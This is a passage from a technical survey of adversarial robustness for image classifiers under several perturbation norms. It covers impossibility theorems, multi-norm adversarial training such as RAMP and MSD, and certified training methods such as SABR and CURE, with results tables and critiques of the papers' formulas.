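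The theorem states that, for every classifier, the error rates under an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 average at least 50%, the same as always answering "+1". Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair mutually exclusive perturbations. The proof follows the noise-free example. The ℓ∞ attacker can subtract 2η·y from every weak feature, which gives these features the distribution they have under the opposite label, and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature. A positive input after the ℓ∞ attack then has the same distribution as a negative input after the ℓ1 attack. Any answer is right for one and wrong for the other, so the accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%.

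The table shows how large each change is in each norm, again for α = 2 and d = 3,072.

| Change | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the strong feature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse all the weak features | 222 | 4 | 0.072 |

As d grows, reversing the weak features takes a larger perturbation in ℓ1 and a smaller one in ℓ∞, while the ℓ2 size needed stays the same. The argument extends to every pair of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. The difference disappears for the ℓ2 norm, which is its own dual.

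The impossibility depends on the budgets, as the conflict did for linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh show that with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η instead of 2η, a non-linear classifier has at most 35% error against the union (for α = 2 and d of at least 200), even if the ℓ1 budget rises to 3. Their classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, so an ℓ1 attacker gains nothing by changing that feature further after flipping its sign.

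This is the distribution from the first section on which an attacker who mixes the two types still defeats every classifier. In the 101-feature example, two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is enough to set every weak feature to 0, and a third of the ℓ1 budget of 3 sets the strong feature to 0. Every input then becomes all zeros, whatever its label. In the noisy version, too, the input contains no information about the label after the mixed attack.

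### Noise against rotations and translations

In their second impossibility result, Tramèr and Boneh replace the ℓ1 attacker with one who rotates or shifts the image. They arrange the features in a grid. All the weak features have the same distribution, so the attacker gains nothing by rearranging them and can only move the strong feature to one of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 7 × 7 = 49.

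A classifier can withstand this attack by ignoring every position the strong feature might occupy, but it then depends on the weak features, which small ℓ∞ noise can reverse. If it uses the strong feature, the attacker can swap that feature with a randomly chosen neighbour. The result is almost indistinguishable from an input in which every feature is weak, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The same is true when the strong feature has the opposite sign, so the attacker can turn one kind of input into something very close to the other, which has nearly the same effect as the ℓ1 attack.

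The resulting lower bound on the average error is 50% minus a term of order 1/√N. For α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has at most 8% error under the ℓ∞ attack and a different one has at most 5% under shifts. Tramèr and Boneh estimated from 100,000 samples that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

Mixing noise with shifts gives an attacker more power than mixing two norms, even against a linear classifier, because the shift may need only part of the budget. If the best move is to swap the strong feature with one particular neighbour, the attacker needs only 2 of the N positions and can use the remaining share of the budget, 1 − 2/N, for noise.

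### Which images fail under which attack

A theorem about the average error does not tell us how many images fail under at least one attack. For two perturbation types q and r, let r be the one with the higher error. An image fails under the union if it fails under r, or if it withstands r and fails under q:

union error = error under r + share of images that withstand r but fail under q.

Jiang and colleagues use this identity to describe two extremes. If every image fails under exactly one type, the union error is 100%, even if the error under each type is about 50%. If every image that fails under q also fails under r, the union error equals the error under r, which is the lowest value possible given the two individual errors.

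The paper describes the second term correctly in words, but its printed formula counts an image that fails under q if some r-change leaves its label correct. It should require that every r-change does. Suppose a network classifies 100 unmodified images correctly, and 30 of them fail under r, 20 fail under q, and 15 fail under both. The union error is 30 + 5 = 35 images. In the printed formula, the second term includes all 20 images that fail under q, because making no change is an allowed r-change. The total is then 50, with the 15 images that fail under both counted twice.

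The identity separates two ways a network trained for a union can fall short. It can be less accurate against its weakest perturbation type than a network trained for that type alone, and it can fail on additional images under another type.

### What training for a union costs

Tramèr and Boneh measured both with adversarial training, so all the figures that follow are accuracies under attack. Their "avg" loss averages the loss over the attacked versions of an image, one for each perturbation type, while their "max" loss uses only the version with the highest loss. Both losses require one attack per perturbation type for each image.

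They also needed a better ℓ1 attack, because an ordinary PGD step for ℓ1 changes only one pixel value, which makes the attack too slow for training. Their attack spreads each step over the 0.5% to 20% of pixel values with the largest gradients. They varied this share at random during training because a fixed share led to overfitting.

For comparison, Tramèr and Boneh trained specialist networks on one perturbation type each. If no jointly trained network beats a specialist on the specialist's own type, accuracy against the union cannot exceed the lowest accuracy that any specialist reaches on its own type. The table shows their reported values for this ceiling and their results for networks trained with the max loss, in percent. The spatial attack shifts the image by up to 3 pixels and rotates it by up to 30 degrees.

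| Dataset and perturbation types | Ceiling | Accuracy on the weakest type | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞ 0.3, ℓ1 10, ℓ2 2 | 71.8 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| MNIST: ℓ∞ 0.3, spatial | 91.4 | 85.6 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ 4/255, ℓ1 2000/255 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ 4/255, spatial | 71.0 | 69.6 | 65.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 was 5.1 points. Lower accuracy on the weakest type accounted for 3.7 points, and images that withstood ℓ1 but failed under ℓ∞ accounted for 1.4. Nearly all images that failed under ℓ∞ therefore also failed under ℓ1, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly under any perturbation. For noise and spatial changes, lower accuracy on the weakest type accounted for only 1.4 points, and images that failed only under the other type accounted for 3.9.

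The specialists did poorly on each other's attacks, but usually no worse than an ordinary network. Under ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ specialist kept 16.4% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training. On MNIST, the specialist kept 12.1% and the ordinary network 12.4%. The ℓ1 specialist on CIFAR-10 kept 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. These results are far from the total exclusion in the theorems. Protecting against a union does reduce robustness, but mainly in comparison with a specialist.

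The 19.4-point gap for the three norms on MNIST is partly a failure of the training method. The first layer of the jointly trained network learned thresholds that hide the gradient from ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, as in the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network from the first section. The jointly trained network kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but only 56.0% under the strongest ℓ2 attack for each image. Hiding the gradient lowers the training loss at least as much as real robustness does. Under ℓ2 PGD, the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks scored 78.1% and the network trained only against ℓ2 attacks scored 74.7%, but under all ℓ2 attacks combined, the ℓ∞ network scored 11.3% and the ℓ2 network scored 71.8%.

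Training with the avg or max loss uses a separate attack for each norm, and each attack searches only its own ball. Maini and colleagues instead train with a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). At every step, MSD computes one candidate per norm by moving in that norm's steepest direction and projecting back onto that norm's ball. It keeps the candidate with the highest loss and starts the next step from there, so the attack can switch between balls.

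On MNIST, with the same three budgets as in the table, MSD reached 58.4% union accuracy. The best competing method in the same tests reached 42.1%, well below the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh had reported for the max loss, so details of training and testing evidently matter a great deal on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, the best of the simpler combinations reached 40.6%, compared with the 47.0% for MSD given in the first section.

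### Whether the gap has shrunk

Later methods reduced the computation needed for training. SAT, by Madaan and colleagues, picks one of the three attacks at random at each training step instead of running all of them. E-AT, Croce and Hein's fine-tuning method from the previous section, does the same with only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tries to preserve the robustness a network already has. Jiang and Singh had found that fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 attacks for one epoch destroyed much of its ℓ∞ robustness. RAMP first picks the two norms on which specialists are least accurate, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. It then adds a term to the max loss that pulls the network's output on the ℓ1-attacked image towards its output on the ℓ∞-attacked version of the same image. The term applies only to images the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.

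When training from scratch, RAMP also uses ordinary training on unmodified images to recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on them. In each epoch, it computes one update from ordinary training and one from adversarial training and compares them layer by layer. Where the two point in broadly the same direction, it mixes part of the ordinary update into the adversarial one.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18, at radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Croce and Hein measured the older methods, and Jiang and Singh added RAMP. All figures are percentages averaged over five training runs, and the attack is AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

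| Method | Unmodified images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg loss | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Max loss | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

MSD's advantage over the max loss disappears in this comparison. RAMP's advantage is 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between training runs. The methods with the highest union accuracy have lost accuracy on ℓ1, where they had some to spare, and gained it on ℓ∞, where accuracy is lowest.

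Jiang and Singh also report 47.4% for a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ alone. If that is the upper limit, RAMP is 2.8 points below it and the max loss 3.4, compared with 5.1 for Tramèr and Boneh in 2019. The comparison is rough, because Tramèr and Boneh used a larger network, smaller budgets and different attacks. Still, most of the apparent progress, 1.7 of the 2.3 points, comes from running the 2019 max loss in the newer set-up.

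The differences between methods are larger at other radii. With the ℓ∞ radius cut to 2/255, networks trained from scratch reached a union accuracy of 59.1% with RAMP, 56.4% with the max loss and 55.4% with E-AT. With the ℓ∞ radius back at 8/255 and the ℓ2 radius raised to 1.5, RAMP reached 37.1%, the max loss 35.6% and E-AT 25.5%. E-AT does badly there because it never trains on ℓ2 attacks, and the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only about 0.61. When Jiang and Singh instead fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network, RAMP and the max loss were nearly equal, at 60.1% and 60.0% for the smaller ℓ∞ radius and 36.9% and 36.6% for the larger ℓ2 radius.

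Larger networks and additional training data raise union accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-70-16 pre-trained with extra data reached 53.3% after fine-tuning with RAMP and 51.6% with E-AT. On ImageNet, with radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1, the best network reached 29.1% with RAMP, against 23.4% with E-AT. Jiang and Singh compared RAMP only with E-AT on these larger networks, so the figures don't show how far either method is from a specialist of the same size.

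According to *S2O* (2026), RAMP with an added penalty based on second-order statistics of the weights gives the best union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the same two alternative sets of radii. *Generalist++* (2025) also compares its method with RAMP, MSD and E-AT, but its "union" is the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. This average can hide a complete failure on one type of perturbation, as it did for the ℓ2-trained network in the first section.

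### Inherent conflict or a limit of present training

One explanation for the remaining gap is that different perturbations require different features, as in the theorems. The ResNet-18 results fit this explanation, since six training methods mostly trade ℓ1 accuracy for ℓ∞ accuracy. The ImageNet results fit it too. Compared with E-AT, RAMP raised the best network's ℓ1 accuracy from 23.8% to 30.0%, but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy from 38.1% to 35.7% and its accuracy on unmodified images from 68.4% to 66.0%.

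The trade-off also appears beyond the ℓp norms. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a matrix of gains and losses in robustness between attack types, measured from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network. The entries sum to −0.355, a net loss. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks (changes to properties such as colour), but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness.

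The theorems are weak evidence about photographs. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distributions are much simpler than real data, and offer the theorems as a sign that the trade-off may be common, not as proof that it is unavoidable. Their impossibility result applies only when the two attackers can make inputs with different labels look alike. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 12, this would require two images whose differences beyond 8/255 add up to at most 12 across all 3,072 values. Photographs of different objects normally differ by far more. A classifier that withstands both attacks on nearly all such images therefore probably exists, but whether training can find it is an open question.

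Several results suggest training is at least part of the problem. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. They interpret this as the networks memorising the images without finding features robust to both attacks. If so, the two types of robustness were compatible on the training images but did not carry over to new ones, and more data might help.

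They also give a case where a simple rule would do better than the trained network. Their spatial attack leaves black pixels at the edges of CIFAR-10 images. A classifier could check for these pixels and pass the image to the spatial specialist if it finds them, and to the ℓ∞ specialist otherwise. It would match each specialist on that specialist's own attack, for an average accuracy of about 77%, compared with 73.0% for the network trained with the avg loss. The same pixels were available to the trained network, but it did not learn to use them as effectively.

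When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a WideResNet-28-10 that had been pre-trained with extra data, RAMP beat E-AT on ℓ∞ (55.9% against 51.8%) and ℓ1 (55.7% against 53.3%), with almost no loss on ℓ2 or unmodified images. E-AT had therefore not reached that network's limit.

The evidence suggests that the trade-off on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets comes mainly from the limits of current training, though a real conflict may remain for some images or for larger budgets. A direct test would train specialist and joint networks on increasing amounts of data and check whether the gap between them closes. Certified training faces the same trade-off but relies on looser estimates of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh expected that certifying several perturbation types would widen the gap between provable robustness and robustness under attack, which was already large for a single type.

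## Training networks that can be certified for several norms

Certified training for one norm usually gives little certified accuracy for other norms. Adversarial training for several norms does not fix this, because the verifiers that Croce and Hein used could certify almost nothing on networks trained that way. *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) addresses both problems with CURE (certified training for union robustness), which trains on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and is tested on ℓ1 as well. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026 under the title given in the first section.

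### A small box around an attacked image

From IBP's output bounds one can compute a bound difference d_i for each wrong class i, the upper bound on that class's score minus the lower bound on the true class's score. IBP certifies an image when every d_i is negative, and IBP training minimises the loss

ln(1 + Σ exp(d_i)), summed over the wrong classes.

Bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) are often far too loose. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tiny network whose wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the true one, but the IBP bound only guarantees that it scores at most 0.6 above. Training on such bounds penalises the network for errors it cannot make, which lowers its accuracy. In practice, tighter bounds produce a loss that is harder to minimise, and plain IBP has given better certified accuracy.

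Müller and colleagues keep IBP but shrink the box. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), handles each training image x as follows:

1. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε, where λ is a fixed ratio between 0 and 1.
2. Run a PGD attack in the ball of radius ε and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. Project this point onto the smaller ball of radius ε − τ, which gives a new centre x′.
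4. Propagate the box of radius τ around x′ with IBP, and train on the resulting loss.

With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

For the linear classifier from the first section, with margin 1.0 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the small box gives the exact worst-case margin. With λ = 0.4, τ is 0.2. The attack finds the corner (−0.5, −0.5), and the projection moves it to (−0.3, −0.3), where the margin is 0.58. The small box can lower the margin by another 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, to 0.3.

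The small box helps in deeper networks, where the slack in the bounds builds up from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the radius of a box by between 10 and 100. In a ReLU, a larger input box can produce a disproportionately larger output box. If the input is centred on −1, a box of radius 0.5 always gives an output of 0, but a box of radius 2 reaches 1 and gives an output box of radius 0.5. They prove that the average output radius grows faster than the input radius when negative centres are more common than positive ones, as they observe in trained networks.

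The SABR loss is not a bound on the worst-case loss, because the worst input may lie outside the small box. A low loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check the whole ball after training.

### What the box loses for ℓ2

For ℓ2, Jiang and colleagues search for the attacked point in a slightly shrunken ℓ2 ball, but still propagate an ℓ∞ box around it. *CTBENCH* explains that one would use a box because the exact shape of an ℓ2 ball is difficult to track after a linear layer and a ReLU.

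The box no longer fits inside the ball. In the linear example, the ℓ2 budget is 0.7 and the worst change within it leaves a margin of 0.3. With λ = 0.4, the box has radius 0.28, and its centre lies 0.42 from x and has a margin of 0.58. At the worst corner of the box, the margin is lower by 0.28 × 1.4 = 0.39, which leaves 0.19. That corner lies 0.81 from x, outside the ball.

In two dimensions, the corners of a box are √2 times as far from its centre as its sides. For a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is √3072, or about 55. A box of radius 0.005, which is 1% of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, therefore has corners 0.28 from its centre.

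Jiang and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 down to 0.00001 and found that both clean and ℓ2 accuracy improved as the box shrank. They chose 0.00001, which makes the box far smaller than a single step of pixel brightness. At that size, the ℓ2 part of CURE is effectively adversarial training, and only the ℓ∞ part trains on bounds over a region of significant size.

### Combining the two losses

Jiang and colleagues first combine the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses in the ways earlier work combined adversarial losses. CURE-Joint takes a weighted average of the two, with equal weights in the experiments. CURE-Max uses the higher loss for each image. CURE-Random trains on ℓ∞ for half of each batch and ℓ2 for the other half, so it needs half as many attacks and bound computations as the other two methods.

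CURE-Max probably trains mostly on ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ loss includes the slack from propagating a sizeable box, while the ℓ2 loss includes almost none, so the ℓ∞ loss will tend to be higher even on images where the network is less robust to ℓ2 perturbations. The results below fit this explanation.

### Bound alignment

CURE-Scratch adds a term to the Max loss that compares an image's bound differences under the two norms. For each norm, it converts the bound differences into a probability distribution with the softmax function, which exponentiates the values and divides them by their sum. It then adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how far one is from the other. The full loss is

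L_Max + η·KL,

with η = 2 in most experiments. Larger values of η lowered clean accuracy, while union accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The KL term applies only to images that IBP already certifies for one of the norms, so as to focus on images that are close to being certified for both. The paper is inconsistent about which norm selects these images, with r in the definition and q in the algorithm. In fine-tuning, the images are selected by the norm for which the network was first trained.

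Suppose there are two wrong classes, with bound differences of −2 and −1 under ℓ∞ and of −1 and 1 under ℓ2. IBP certifies the image for ℓ∞ only. The softmax gives (0.27, 0.73) for ℓ∞ and (0.12, 0.88) for ℓ2, and the divergence is 0.08. Now suppose that the ℓ2 differences are 3 and 4. This is much worse, since both wrong classes might now win, but the divergence falls to 0. The softmax is again (0.27, 0.73), because adding the same number to every entry does not change it.

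As printed, the KL term aligns the pattern of the bounds across wrong classes but not their overall level, so the Max loss has to push the ℓ2 differences below zero. If the term also included the true class, whose difference is 0, it would depend on the level too.

### The theorem behind the alignment

Jiang and colleagues derive the alignment term from a theorem about binary classification. It starts from the identity in the previous section, by which the union error is the error under r plus the share of images that withstand r but fail under q. The theorem states that

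R_union(f) − R_r* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R_φ*) + E[max φ(d_r·d_q/λ)].

Here R_r* is the lowest robust error of any classifier under r. φ is a loss used in place of the error count, such as the logistic loss, R_φ is its average over the data, and R_φ* is the lowest possible average. ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into excess error. In the last term, d_r and d_q are the bound differences under the two norms, λ is any positive number (not SABR's ratio), and the average includes only images that IBP certifies for r. Since φ is small for large positive inputs, this term is small when d_r and d_q have the same sign and are both far from zero.

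The inequality does not hold as stated, because the paper defines R_φ on unmodified images while the left side includes errors under attack. A counterexample is a classifier that is right on every image but wrong a tiny distance away from each, on data where some other classifier is perfectly robust. Its union error is 100% and R_r* is 0. Its loss on unmodified images can be as low as possible, so the ψ⁻¹ term is 0. IBP certifies no image, so the last term is also 0, and the theorem would imply that 100% is at most 0. Defining R_φ as the worst-case loss would remove this counterexample, but the proof relies on a result about errors on unmodified inputs.

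Restricting the last term to images certified by IBP causes another gap. Suppose 10 of 100 images withstand r but IBP is too loose to prove it, and all 10 fail under q. They add 10 percentage points to the union error, but the right side does not necessarily include them.

Even a corrected theorem would not lead directly to the KL term. The product d_r·d_q favors bounds that agree in sign, whereas the KL term compares softmax distributions and, as printed, ignores the sign. The theorem is better read as a reason to pay attention to images certified for only one norm. Whether bound alignment works has to be judged from the experiments.

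### Gradient projection and fine-tuning

CURE also borrows gradient projection, RAMP's method of mixing part of an ordinary training update into the robust one. Let g_n and g_c be the changes that an epoch of ordinary training and an epoch of certified training make to a layer's weights, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. The layer's new change is

(1 − β)·g_c + β·max(0, c)·g_n,

with β = 0.5. The procedure starts only once the training radius, which grows gradually at first, has reached its full size. It adds about 6% to the training cost.

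CURE-Finetune starts from a network trained with SABR for ℓ∞ alone and trains it further with the Max loss and bound alignment for a fifth of the usual number of epochs. Training on ℓ2 normally reduces the network's existing ℓ∞ robustness. The KL term, which applies to images already certified for ℓ∞, is meant to limit this reduction.

### How the certificates are computed

All the networks have seven layers, mostly convolutional. Jiang and colleagues certify them with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds a network's scores by linear functions of the input instead of by a box. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases where individual ReLUs are on or off.

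A linear function is easy to minimise over any ℓp ball, so the same verifier can handle several norms. The main text mentions this verifier only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but according to the appendix it also certified robustness in ℓ1.

Linear bounds can still be loose for ℓ2. For example, if a network applies a ReLU to each of 100 inputs and adds the results, an ℓ2 change of length 1 from the all-zero input can raise the sum to at most 10, by changing every input by 0.1. A verifier that looks at each ReLU separately must allow each input to range from −1 to 1. The best linear upper bound is then (x + 1)/2, and the 100 bounds together allow a sum of 55. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) introduces a relaxation that keeps more of the ball's shape and proves that it can be up to √n times tighter for a network with one neuron. In its experiments, on models with up to 65,000 neurons, ordinary bound propagation was notably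 loose for ℓ2.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1, in percent.

| Training | Union | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only (SABR) | 3.5 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 51.8 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| CURE-Joint | 21.4 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 51.3 |
| CURE-Max | 16.8 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 51.5 |
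| CURE-Random | 24.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 26.3 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 49.5 |
| CURE-Finetune | 29.3 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 40.2 |

Training for both norms clearly helps, but the gap between union accuracy and an ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy is larger than it was in adversarial training. The ℓ∞ specialist certifies 36.3%, and the best union accuracy is 7.0 points lower. Weaker ℓ∞ robustness accounts for 6.1 of those points, and images that fail only under another norm account for the other 0.9. RAMP's union accuracy under attack was 2.8 points below an ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy under attack, even though its ℓ1 budget was 12 instead of 1. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it fits what Tramèr and Boneh expected of certified training.

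CURE-Finetune has the highest union accuracy, 3.0 points above CURE-Scratch, but the lowest accuracy on unmodified images, 9.3 points below CURE-Scratch.

In the ablation, adding bound alignment to CURE-Max raised union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%, and adding gradient projection raised it to 26.3%. The gain looks large partly because CURE-Max is a weak starting point. CURE-Random, which has neither addition and takes less compute to train, reached 24.0%, more than CURE-Max with bound alignment. Jiang and colleagues say they built on the Max loss because it performed relatively well, but it was the best of the three simple losses in only one of their five settings. Adding alignment and projection to CURE-Random would be a natural next test.

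The 56.5% for the ℓ2 specialist is surprisingly high because its training was close to plain adversarial training, which usually produces networks that are hard to verify, and the verifier belongs to the family that *SDP-CROWN* found loose for ℓ2. Jiang and colleagues also report that their ℓ2 training outperforms a leading deterministic ℓ2 defence on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 certificates merit checking with an independent verifier. If the certificates are correct and the bounds are loose, the true ℓ2 robustness is higher still.

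### Other datasets and radii

This table gives union certified accuracy in the other four settings, with budgets in the order ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1.

| Training | MNIST (0.1, 0.5, 1) | MNIST (0.3, 1, 2) | CIFAR-10 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | TinyImageNet (1/255, 36/255, 72/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only (SABR) | 94.9 | 38.5 | 60.3 | 12.9 |
| ℓ2 only | 2.6 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| CURE-Joint | 97.2 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 18.8 |
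| CURE-Max | 96.8 | 46.5 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CURE-Random | 96.9 | 50.3 | 58.9 | 23.5 |
| CURE-Scratch | 97.5 | 70.5 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| CURE-Finetune | 96.5 | 63.2 | 59.7 | 16.6 |

At small radii, training for ℓ∞ alone is nearly enough. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the ℓ∞ specialist's union accuracy equals its ℓ∞ accuracy. CURE-Scratch raises union accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers accuracy on unmodified images by 3.2 points. Fine-tuning and the other three variants that train from scratch do worse than the specialist.

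The largest gain is on MNIST at the larger radii, where CURE-Scratch reaches 70.5%. Its accuracy is 89.4% for ℓ∞, 85.9% for ℓ2 and 71.5% for ℓ1, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from ℓ1, the norm it never trains on. An ℓ1 budget of 2 lets an attacker change two pixels from black to white, a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.41, which is outside the ℓ2 ball. Training on ℓ1 attacks as well might therefore help.

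Gradient projection also matters more on MNIST. CURE-Max reached 46.5%, bound alignment raised this to 51.6%, and projection raised it to 70.5%. Jiang and colleagues attribute a 24-point gain to projection, but that figure includes the gain from bound alignment. Bound alignment, which the theorem motivated, added 5.1 points on MNIST and 6.8 on CIFAR-10, while projection, which was taken from RAMP, added 18.9 and 2.7.

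CURE-Joint and CURE-Random have the same figures in all five columns of the paper's MNIST results at the larger radii, including accuracy on unmodified images. Their results against other perturbations differ, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, CURE-Random beat CURE-Scratch by 5.3 points, but the verifier ran on only 170 images, so this is a gap of nine images (40 against 31). CURE-Random also certified 44 images for ℓ∞, compared with 33 for the ℓ∞ specialist. A network trained for two norms would not normally beat a specialist at its own norm by that much, so the specialist may have been poorly tuned for this dataset, or the sample may be too small to rank the methods.

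Jiang and colleagues report gains in union robustness over ℓ∞ training of 32.0 percentage points on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on TinyImageNet, although they write in their abstract that robustness rises "to" these figures. No single variant achieves all three gains. The MNIST gain comes from CURE-Scratch (70.5% against 38.5%), the CIFAR-10 gain from CURE-Finetune (29.3% against 3.5%) and the TinyImageNet gain from CURE-Random (23.5% against 12.9%).

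### Whether CURE was the first

MMR-Universal preceded CURE by five years, although Jiang and colleagues call CURE the first deterministic method for training networks that can be certified for several norms and do not cite MMR-Universal. Before CURE, *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* also trained networks for ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates together, but its certificates come from randomized smoothing and are probabilistic. CURE does seem to be the first such deterministic method that uses bound propagation and works on networks with millions of weights.

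The CIFAR-10 scores of the two deterministic methods do not show which is better, because the methods were tested with different ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. MMR-Universal certified 35.4% of images at budgets of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ1. CURE-Scratch certified 61.2% with the same ℓ∞ budget, a larger ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and a smaller ℓ1 budget of 0.5.

MMR-Universal and CURE-Scratch can be compared on MNIST because CURE's threat model contains the other one. MMR-Universal certified 79.2% at budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and CURE-Scratch certified 97.5% at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. CURE is therefore better on this dataset, though its network is also much larger. Only a small part of the advantage comes from training for several norms, because SABR training for ℓ∞ alone already certified 94.9% at CURE's budgets.

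### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to get deterministic certificates is to limit how fast a network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant K in a given norm if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the certificate for a general ℓp norm. If the score of the predicted class exceeds every other score by at least m, the label cannot change as long as

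‖δ‖_p < m / (2^(1/q)·K), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The factor 2^(1/q) appears because the attacker can lower one score while raising another. It is 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build layers whose Lipschitz constants are known by design, so that a certificate needs only one run of the network, which takes far less computation than a verifier that splits ReLUs.

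In principle, one margin gives a certificate for every norm in which the network's Lipschitz constant is known. For linear classifiers, these certificates are exact. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii for a linear classifier on top of a linear projection by dividing the same margin by the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the combined weights, respectively.

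One usually bounds the Lipschitz constant K of a deep network by multiplying the constants of its layers, and a design that keeps this product small in one norm can let it grow in another. For example, a layer that maps (x₁, x₂) to ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2) preserves ℓ2 length, so its ℓ2 constant is 1, but it maps (1, 1) to (√2, 0), and its ℓ∞ constant is √2. Applying the layer twice returns the original input, so ten such layers have a true ℓ∞ constant of 1, while the product of their ℓ∞ constants is 32.

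One could instead certify ℓ∞ robustness through the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, but covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget. A network that controls its Lipschitz constants in several norms at once would avoid this. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a network, or any other deterministic successor to CURE for several norms.

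## Randomized smoothing for several norms at once

Randomized smoothing doesn't need the verifiers of the previous section, and one Gaussian certificate covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with no extra computation. But the ℓ∞ ball it covers is very small, and three proofs from 2020 show that other kinds of noise can't enlarge it much. Some later papers report larger certificates for several norms, but it is not always clear which classifier those certificates apply to.

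### One Gaussian certificate for three norms

As the first section explained, a Gaussian certificate with ℓ2 radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) also gives an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. It covers every ℓ1 change smaller than R as well, because no change has a larger ℓ2 norm than ℓ1 norm. Neither radius can be larger if p_A is all we know. For ℓ1, the worst case is a flat decision boundary that depends on a single pixel, and for ℓ∞ it is one that weighs all pixels equally. The certificate therefore covers a union with budgets ε₁, ε₂ and ε∞ exactly when

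max(ε₁, ε₂, √d·ε∞) < R.

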